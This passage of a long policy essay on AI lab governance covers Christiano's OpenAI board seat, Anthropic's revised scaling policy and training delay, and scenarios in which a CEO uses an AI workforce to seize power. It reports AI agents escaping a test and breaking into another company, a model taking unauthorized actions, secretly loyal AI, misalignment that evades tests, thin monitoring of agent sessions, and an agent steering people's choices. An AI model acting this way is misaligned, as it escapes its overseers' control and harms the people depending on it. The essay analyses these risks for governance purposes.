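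Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could make them improve very quickly. He also worries that because companies train agents to maximize reward, the agents could undermine human control and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

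He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices.

Christiano's views make it hard to describe him as captured when he arrived. He also has the technical knowledge to question what management tells him, and his observer's seat may let him hear about problems earlier. But capture usually develops over time, as an overseer gets to know the people he supervises and comes to see their difficulties as his own. An overseer who believes his presence makes the company safer also has a reason to avoid a fight that might force him out. Christiano has only one vote on the committee, and his appointment doesn't clarify whether the committee's powers cover internal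 testing.

He suggests that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible standard. By that standard, nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the committee did its job that summer, because OpenAI hasn't published what the committee knew or did before the attack.

### What employees could stop

Staff without formal power can sometimes restrain a leader. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to report on a confrontation between employees and Greg Brockman. It begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company post about AI policy.

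In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring back a chief executive. This time they used it against one of the company's most senior leaders, which is some evidence that they don't automatically side with whoever is in charge. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson worried that the 2023 revolt would encourage staff to defy their boards, but staff who are willing to defy a board can also restrain executives.

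Employees can only object to what they know about, though. Kwon had shown them the policy post. About a week earlier, one team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, but even the leaders who handled the July outage did not hear about it. Employees were willing to confront the company's president, but most had presumably never heard of the test, so they could do nothing about it.

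## Anthropic's decisions to loosen a rule and delay training, 2026

When OpenAI's agents got loose, the staff on duty had no clear rule about when to stop a test. Anthropic had a rule about when to stop training its models, but its leaders dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a company shouldn't promise to stop while its competitors carry on. Nine months later, the same leaders delayed training their next large model without waiting for any competitor to do the same. These decisions are a good test of whether the public should rely on leaders' promises or on their judgment.

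### The old rule and the new one

The rule was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic called it a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

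The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 24 February 2026, commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

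- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

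Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk assessment, and it kept its existing safeguards.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against the revision but not veto it. The policy's change log doesn't record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

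The revision also gave the trustees a narrow binding check. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. But the chief executive and the scaling officer can influence whether the case depends on that argument, and the board could later remove the requirement without the trust's consent.

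### How a promise can distort a test

Anthropic's official reason for the change was that overall risk depends on every developer. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who had criticized nonprofit boards, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives a different main reason for it: the old promise was interfering with the company's judgment about its own models.

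The old policy's next levels seemed to require protecting model files against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach those levels within two years. The people testing a model therefore knew that concluding it had reached them could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

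The pressure matters because the evidence is often unclear, and when it could support two answers, people are likely to find reasons for the one that lets them continue. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models wouldn't help novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either.

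Karnofsky thinks some public targets are useful. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their restrictions), because many busy teams knew they had to contribute. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and compares them to a runner trying for a personal record instead of a world record. Anthropic now publishes such goals and grades itself on them. One was to become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

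Karnofsky's account of the distortion is convincing, but it doesn't settle what to do about it. The pressure arose because the company that tested the model would also be harmed by a bad result. Anthropic reduced the harm a bad result would do to it, but it could have kept the promise and let outsiders judge the results. Karnofsky answers that outside review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers were hard to find. The new policy required outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. By November Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, so the obstacles he cites were probably easier to overcome than they looked in February.

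Williams and Freund reacted badly to the revision at first but later saw it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rule, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honor. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also suggested that Anthropic could have required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, a commitment that would be easy to make and wouldn't depend on competitors.

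Karnofsky rejects the complaint that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because this revision took him about a year. But Anthropic lists four more versions by 8 July, less than five months after this one. Revisions can strengthen oversight, as when Anthropic gave the trustees more say over outside review that April, but the same procedure can also weaken it.

### The delay announced in November

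In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He was worried about how much faster AI had been advancing since the summer, and about what more capable agents could have done in the attack on Hugging Face. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his fear that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet". According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

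On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to run it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if progress by January didn't satisfy the company.

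Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. And it adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

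Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. By contrast, Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

It isn't clear who made the November decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing it, in which Amodei wrote "We recently decided" and mentioned no vote by the directors or the trustees. He may have consulted both, but no published rule required him to. It would be odd to want such a rule, because the delay was a protective action. Ending the delay will be an expansive action, and Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone other than its management has to agree that the model's security and alignment are good enough.

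### What discretion allowed

Defenders of executive discretion can point out that Anthropic's policy apparently didn't require the delay and would have let the company start training in November. Amodei describes American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to say that no competitor was close. Anthropic also had not announced that its competitors' precautions were better than its own.

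Discretion also avoided the difficulty Karnofsky described. The old policy would have triggered a pause only if Anthropic found that a model had reached a particular level of danger. In November, before the model existed, the company's leaders could act on the simpler judgment that their security and alignment work wasn't good enough yet. Acting this early is especially useful against theft, because better security helps most if it is in place before the model can be stolen.

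Amodei and his co-founders could also do this without fearing that shareholders would replace them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees only in part, because he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice for reasons outsiders can't see.

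Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not revolt, so the founders did not need their votes to defeat them. The delay therefore doesn't show how useful protection from investors was. Those votes would matter more if a delay lasted a year while customers left for a competitor.

The delay counts against Karnofsky's pessimism in February, when he wrote that he didn't believe a policy like this one would make any frontier company "actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development" by much. Strictly speaking, he could still be right, because Anthropic's leaders acted outside the policy and six weeks may not be much. But they accepted a delay that they had been unwilling to promise in advance.

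### How much did the delay achieve?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of the six-week delay using a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and models can keep improving their methods in December, then use them when pretraining starts in January.

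The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to each new model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions, so the comparison between the two measures is more informative than the exact numbers.

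Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if Lifland's estimate is right, the delay sets Anthropic's technical progress back by only a few days, though the company could still lose sales by launching a product later. The estimate does not include the benefit of better security, which could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

### What one leader grants, that leader can withdraw

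Anthropic's leaders can end the delay, the release pause or the 14-day wait whenever they choose. On 2 December, the company's website still listed the July version of the policy as current, so Anthropic had not yet written the new wait into its formal rules. Amodei described the measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had already objected to relying on such decisions after both companies paused some training in the summer. He called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious controls.

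Outsiders can't easily verify the November delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would be so serious a deception that an employee would expose it. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could answer the question more reliably, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting them in. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that monitoring achieves little without penalties. Amodei had compared his proposed evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf answers that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them. He also notes that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his worries in September.

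Amodei makes an even larger promise in his essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has the same weakness that Karnofsky found in the old policy, because the people who would have to reach that conclusion are the ones who would lose the most from it.

### Why competitors have little reason to follow

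A company that slows down helps its competitors unless they slow down too. In a statement that Downes quotes, Anthropic had said that a pause by one lab would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Whether a competitor also slows down depends partly on whether it expects Anthropic to keep to the slower pace.

Suppose a competitor values the outcomes as follows.

| | Anthropic stays slow | Anthropic speeds up again |
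|---|---|---|
| Competitor slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Competitor races | 3 | 2 |

This competitor would like everyone to slow down, but its worst outcome is to be the only one that does. If *p* is the chance that Anthropic stays slow, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so the competitor should slow down only if *p* exceeds two-thirds. A promise that Anthropic's leaders can revoke at any time may not convince it that *p* is that high, especially since they revoked an earlier one in February.

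Monitoring can help even without penalties. If evaluators would quickly reveal a reversal, a competitor that had slowed down could react before it fell far behind. If that raised its worst outcome from 0 to 1, the competitor would only need to believe that the other lab was more likely than not to keep to its slowdown.

A competitor that mainly wants to win is harder to persuade. If racing while Anthropic stays slow is worth 5 to it, racing is better whatever Anthropic does, and even an unbreakable promise to stay slow would only guarantee it an easy victory. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause this way. Anthropic would do better to promise to slow down only if such a competitor did too. Anthropic's February policy makes a similar promise to match competitors' precautions. But Anthropic judges whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough,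 and Karnofsky expects little good or harm from that part of the policy.

### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei wants a law, which could bind the competitors as well. In June he proposed letting the government block dangerous models, which critics were likely to see as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's position, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay adds required risk assessments, outside evaluators at every frontier company, and limits on training or deploying models whose safeguards haven't kept pace with their abilities. The government could also block training and internal deployment. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

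He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before any frontier company uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted on its own. Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of this length would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but thinks the wait should be longer, and that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China.

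The details of a law determine whether it would restrain companies without giving the government too much discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Auditors could check these shares without deciding whether a particular model was safe. Another option is to let outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and to penalize any company above a limit. This would target the danger more directly, but the estimates would be subjective, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Anthropic has good reason to take that possibility seriously after its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make what he calls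 "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

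## What a chief executive could do once AI replaces the staff

A law like the one Amodei wants would still depend on employees to notice and report violations by their own company. Employees also have a more basic power, because a chief executive can't carry out a training run alone. Musk's and Zuckerberg's directors can't remove them, but both men still need engineers who will do what they ask. The argument that discretion becomes more dangerous as AI improves depends heavily on what happens when a leader no longer needs those employees.

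### Why leaders have needed other people

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) what a leader could do once AI replaces the staff. Even dictators rely on soldiers to obey orders, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

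Employees can restrain a company's leader by refusing an order, leaking it or resigning. OpenAI's staff used this power to bring back Altman in 2023 and to make Brockman back down in 2026. Employees won't always use it well, but a leader who plans something plainly illegal has to expect some of them to object.

The more people a chief executive needs to carry out an illegitimate plan, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If each person has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 92% with 50 people (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and 14% with three. Needing many people makes legitimate secrets harder to keep too, but it helps protect the public from illegitimate ones. Real employees influence each other, so they may all go along or all rebel, but a chief executive who needs no employees doesn't have to worry about them leaking the plan or rebelling.

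AI systems that do the employees' work would remove this limit just as control of the company became most valuable. An AI system that can do a lab's research can also help build a better successor, so the lab's lead may grow while fewer people know what it has built. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

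Forethought describes several ways a leader could use such a workforce. AI systems could be openly loyal to him, for example because the company trained them to follow any legal instruction from management. They could be secretly loyal, serving one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Or he could have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at hacking, political strategy or weapons design. These dangers reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI could help a chief executive make later systems secretly loyal, and those systems could give his opponents bad advice.

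### Kastner's scenario

In October 2025 Alex Kastner published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an AI Futures Project story about how this might happen. The story draws heavily on Forethought's report and makes four assumptions.

1. Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Nobody can confidently check what goals an AI system has, because the tests don't work or because the company doesn't run them.
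3. One company in one country has a commanding lead.
4. Its chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what an AI system's goals are, the chief executive can't easily make sure they match his own.

By July 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human, and AI runs most of its software research. The chief executive expects the government to panic soon and perhaps nationalize the company. He wants a wonderful future for humanity and also likes being in control. In August he orders an AI assistant, which never refuses him, to make the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees give him the access he still lacks. He plans to decide later whether to use the systems' loyalty.

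The President then puts a committee of officials and company representatives in charge of OpenBrain. The committee decides by vote and takes away the chief executive's special access. This is a strong binding check, but it comes after the decision that mattered most, because the AI is already loyal to the chief executive and passes that loyalty on to its successor.

In early 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and get permission to test OpenBrain's AI, but their own systems are too weak to find anything. By the end of the year, the AI is spreading through the economy, the government and the military, and a politician close to OpenBrain's chief executive wins the presidency. Without staging a coup, the chief executive becomes the president's adviser and gradually replaces the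 other advisers with people loyal to him, until he is making the president's decisions.

Members of the AI Futures Project's team guessed that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator was between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50%, the overall chance is 1% to 10%. Counting takeovers by small groups would raise it. The team's tenfold disagreement shows how little evidence there is. The guesses don't depend on events following this particular story. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but thinks that countermeasures could make it very low.

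### How much of the work AI already does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the labs have disclosed about handing AI research over to AI agents. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Anthropic's announcement of its November 2026 models |
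| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic's estimate, based on Claude's ratings |
| OpenAI's internal coding-agent sessions that its monitor escalated for review | 0.001–0.01% | OpenAI's description of its monitoring |
| Anthropic's agent sessions that people review for safety | About 0.0001% or less | A calculation from Anthropic's weekly counts |

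Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic found no category of work that Claude did entirely on its own.

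The figures on human review also come from the companies. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and escalated about 1,000, many of them deliberate tests. At Anthropic, software flags about 100,000 sessions a week, and people look at about 50 of those. The software flags one or two sessions in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million.

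Pistillo and colleagues summarize both companies' figures as less than 0.01%. The figures count only people who look for dangerous behavior, not engineers who read the code an agent wrote for them. Anthropic's count also covers only its most-used internal platform. Still, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, far more than a safety team could watch without relying on other AI systems.

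Outsiders have had trouble checking how much AI speeds up a lab's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary of METR's published findings in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase.

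Even when AI writes most of the code, people still choose the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear that a misaligned AI system will take over the research, so they consider the handoff complete when no human is involved. A chief executive could become dangerous earlier, when only a few senior people are still involved. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the final go/no-go decisions, which AI has taken over least. The last people with any influence over the research could therefore include those whom the staff used to restrain.

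A chief executive could gain more power without seeking it, because companies have a strong commercial reason to involve fewer people. Anthropic has reported that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the company could remove all that waiting, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time.

Kastner's second assumption also looks more plausible than it did. In 2025 Forethought wrote that the deception researchers could train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. By November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests had failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A secret loyalty to a person might be easier or harder to detect, but a clean test result is weak evidence that a model has no such loyalty.

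The labs still need their staff. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that can design its own successor without people. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The labs have to take such an appeal seriously as long as losing these employees would set them back. If AI could do the same work, the employees could still complain or go to the press, but threatening to resign would achieve very little.

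### Could a company overpower a state?

Governments have armies, police and courts, and can cut off a data center's electricity. Even without using force, the Pentagon seriously damaged Anthropic's business in a few days, and the NSA reportedly got three labs to pause their cryptography research. It's therefore reasonable to doubt that a chief executive could defeat the United States, however capable the AI.

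Forethought considers four ways to seize power with military AI. Autonomous weapons might give too much weight to one person's orders, have secret loyalties, or be vulnerable to hacking, or a leader might secretly build his own force. None of the four would work yet. The first three would work only after the military had replaced many soldiers with machines, though perhaps not most of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. The fourth would require factories and robots that can produce weapons quickly without attracting attention.

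In Kastner's story, the chief executive doesn't have to take power by force because the government gives it to him voluntarily. Officials come to depend on his AI because it's useful, and they merge his competitors into his project because they fear China. Whether he could win a battle matters much less than whether the government checks the AI's loyalties before depending on it.

Kastner thinks an "appropriately concerned government" could prevent such a takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing bad goals by accident. In his story, the government mostly ignores AI until August 2027. The real government was threatening companies, restricting models and investigating accidents in 2026, which makes the scenario less likely. But officials were mostly concerned with military use, hacking and accidents, and they could watch all of these closely without asking whose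 instructions a lab's internal models would ultimately follow.

A chief executive could also misuse an AI workforce without taking over a country. He could restart a test that engineers would have refused to run, keep an accident from the directors, or prepare a campaign to discredit a regulator. This would require far less capable AI than a takeover, and he could do it without a government first depending on him. The case for a check on his discretion is therefore strong even if a dictatorship is very unlikely.

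### What rival labs could prevent

If several labs have similar AI, they can inspect each other's systems and warn the government, and no leader has capabilities that everyone else lacks. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project, though still serious with several.

OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to six months in early 2028. That isn't an extraordinary lead by today's standards, but it matters more if AI progress speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. At ten times the earlier pace, it equals five years. Rivals restrain the leading lab's chief executive only if they speed up too, or if they catch up before he can use his lead.

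Competition also gives labs a reason to remove staff from research, because a company that keeps people in charge of it for safety's sake may fall behind one that doesn't. So while competition makes it harder for one leader to take over, it also weakens the employees who might have stopped him.

Governments could remove the restraint altogether by merging the labs. Forethought acknowledges that a single project might reduce the pressure to race and protect models better from theft. But no independent lab could check its work, and the government and military would depend on one supplier. Forethought recommends against a merger unless other dangers make it necessary.

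### Whether anyone else can be trusted with the power

Boards and governments could abuse AI too. Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. In one of its examples, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single official, who secretly makes the AI loyal to himself. In another, a president replaces civil servants with AI that follows his directives, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude was much less extreme, but it was also an attempt to remove limits on the government's use of AI.

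This is a good reason not to transfer the chief executive's control to a president or a board, but a much weaker reason to deny other people a veto. Directors who can stop a training run might block useful work or demand favors in return for their consent, but they couldn't use a veto to make the AI work for them.

Most of Forethought's proposals would give more people information and the power to refuse. It recommends that outside auditors inspect models for secret loyalties, that security rules apply even to the most senior executives, and that contracts let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. It also recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development after AI could replace them. These measures would take money and time, and a determined leader could try to cancel them, but he would have to do it while other people could still object.

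A veto is less useful if the people who hold it rely on the company's AI to understand what they are voting on. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. Some might have chosen it anyway. But directors with no independent source of advice could approve nearly everything and sincerely believe they had made up their own minds, as the members of Kastner's committee do.

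### The argument from a leader's good character

A defender of discretion can accept these dangers and answer that somebody will control the most capable AI, and that a careful and decent leader would be safer than a reckless competitor, a hostile government or an AI system that nobody controls. On this argument, checks make the world more dangerous if they slow him down enough for one of these to overtake him.

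This is a serious argument and may be correct about a particular leader, but every leader can make it about himself. If the heads of five labs each believe that theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong. Musk's fear of Hassabis in 2017 didn't persuade his own co-founders to trust him with the same power. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a related warning from Altman that people who fear AI will escape human control and "feel a need to protect the world" could leave control with a few people. Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei. Altman has an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor, but his warning applies just as well to OpenAI.

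The argument also compares a good leader with a bad one, but in practice a lab chooses whether to put a check on its leader. A check would take up some of a good leader's time and occasionally make him accept a mistaken refusal, which could be a serious disadvantage in a close race. But if he turns out not to be good, the check may be the only thing that stops him.

#### What outsiders can learn beforehand

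A chief executive's good record is weaker evidence than it seems of how he would use unchecked power, because he has reasons to behave well while other people can dismiss him, sue him or quit. Suppose the public is 90% confident that he would never abuse such power, and he then goes several years without a serious abuse. If a trustworthy leader had a 95% chance of such a record and an untrustworthy one had an 85% chance, Bayes' rule raises the public's confidence only to about 91%. Even people who worked closely with Altman for years gave sharply different accounts of his honesty.

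A leader gives better evidence of his intentions when he accepts limits that he can't later remove. Someone who never intends to abuse his power loses relatively little by agreeing to them. Musk's promise to give up control of OpenAI was weak evidence because he could revoke it. Amodei's support for a law that would bind Anthropic is better evidence, though he and his co-founders also arranged to keep a majority of the general votes. Such limits also make a leader's character less important, though accepting them doesn't prove that he is good.

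#### How power selects and changes people

The head of a frontier lab has usually wanted the job very much, raised billions of dollars and won several fights over control. This takes determination and the ability to convince others that one means well. A good leader needs these qualities, but they would also help a bad one get the job.

Power may corrupt whoever gets it. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) tested this with games in which leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more choices were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. More honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. A laboratory game is very different from running an AI company, so this is only modest evidence against relying on a chief executive's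 character.

Kastner's chief executive changes too. He founded OpenBrain to cure diseases and fix climate change, and takes the decisive step partly because he thinks the government will misuse AI. At that point he is only keeping an option open. He discusses the plan with an AI assistant that never refuses a request, and becomes more convinced the longer they talk. An employee might have told him that the plan was treason. So when AI replaces his staff, even a leader with good intentions has fewer people to tell him that he is wrong.

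Forethought suspects that many leaders would consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity appeared. If so, removing the opportunity early could prevent most attempts without anyone having to identify the dangerous leaders.

Kastner also points out that a selfish leader has a reason to hold back. An AI system that serves him would look the same from the outside as one that is using him until it can take over, and he can't inspect its goals any better than his auditors can. But this is more likely to deter a cautious leader than a reckless one.

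## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven real cases and Kastner's scenario. Most involve more than one decision, so some cells have two entries.

| Case | Who decided | How fast | Protective or expansive | Reversible? | What a check cost, or would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's bid for OpenAI, 2017 | Musk proposed, his co-founders refused | About six weeks | His control: expansive. The refusal: protective | The refusal, yes. His control, only if he agreed | OpenAI lost its largest donor and spent a year looking for money |
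| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Four directors | Secret planning, then a reversal within five days | Protective in intent | Yes | The dismissal nearly destroyed the company, and three of the four left the board |
| Anthropic's trust and founders, 2026 | Amodei on daily matters, the board above him | Amodei can act at once, the trustees need weeks | Either | A release, partly. The structure, only if several groups agree | Almost no delay, because the trustees have no veto over a release |
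| The Pentagon's deadline, 2026 | Amodei refused, Altman agreed | Two to three days | The refusal: protective. OpenAI's contract: expansive | The contract, only with the Pentagon's consent | Probably little for OpenAI, because the Pentagon had six months to replace Claude |
| Mythos and the cryptography findings, 2026 | Company leaders, later with the government | Months | Restricting access: protective | Secrecy, yes. Publication, no | A somewhat higher risk of a leak |
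| OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026 | On-call staff, and someone OpenAI hasn't named | 54 days from first sighting to stop | Stopping: protective. Restarting: expansive | The test, yes. The break-in, no | Perhaps a few days to review the restart |
| Anthropic's looser rule and training delay, 2026 | The board approved the rule. Anthropic hasn't said who approved the delay | About a year for the rule, no deadline for the delay | The rule: expansive. The delay: protective | Yes | A veto could have kept the old rule, along with its pressure on testers |
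| Kastner's scenario, 2027 | One chief executive | As soon as he chose | Expansive | No, once later systems inherit the loyalty | A few days for a second approval |

Only two of the eight cases involved a deadline of days or hours. The Pentagon invented the deadline in one, and in the other OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents in May or June, before a delay of hours mattered. In the real cases, missing information caused more of the harm than waiting for consent, which caused little in any of them. This fits Eisenhardt's finding that computer companies that made decisions quickly were well informed rather than autocratic.

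The cases differ most in the effect of a week's delay. OpenAI would have lost little by waiting a week to sign the Pentagon contract or restart the tests, but a week's delay in stopping the agents gave them time to break into another company. Altman's dismissal is the only case in which people using a check on executive power did serious damage, and they had acted as secretly and quickly as any chief executive.

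These eight cases aren't a fair sample, because most became public through a lawsuit, a leak, an accident or a quarrel. If a chief executive quietly made a good decision alone, or a director quietly talked him out of a bad one, there would be little to study. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often discretion works, but a simple model can help show when a second opinion is worth seeking.

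### A second judge with a veto

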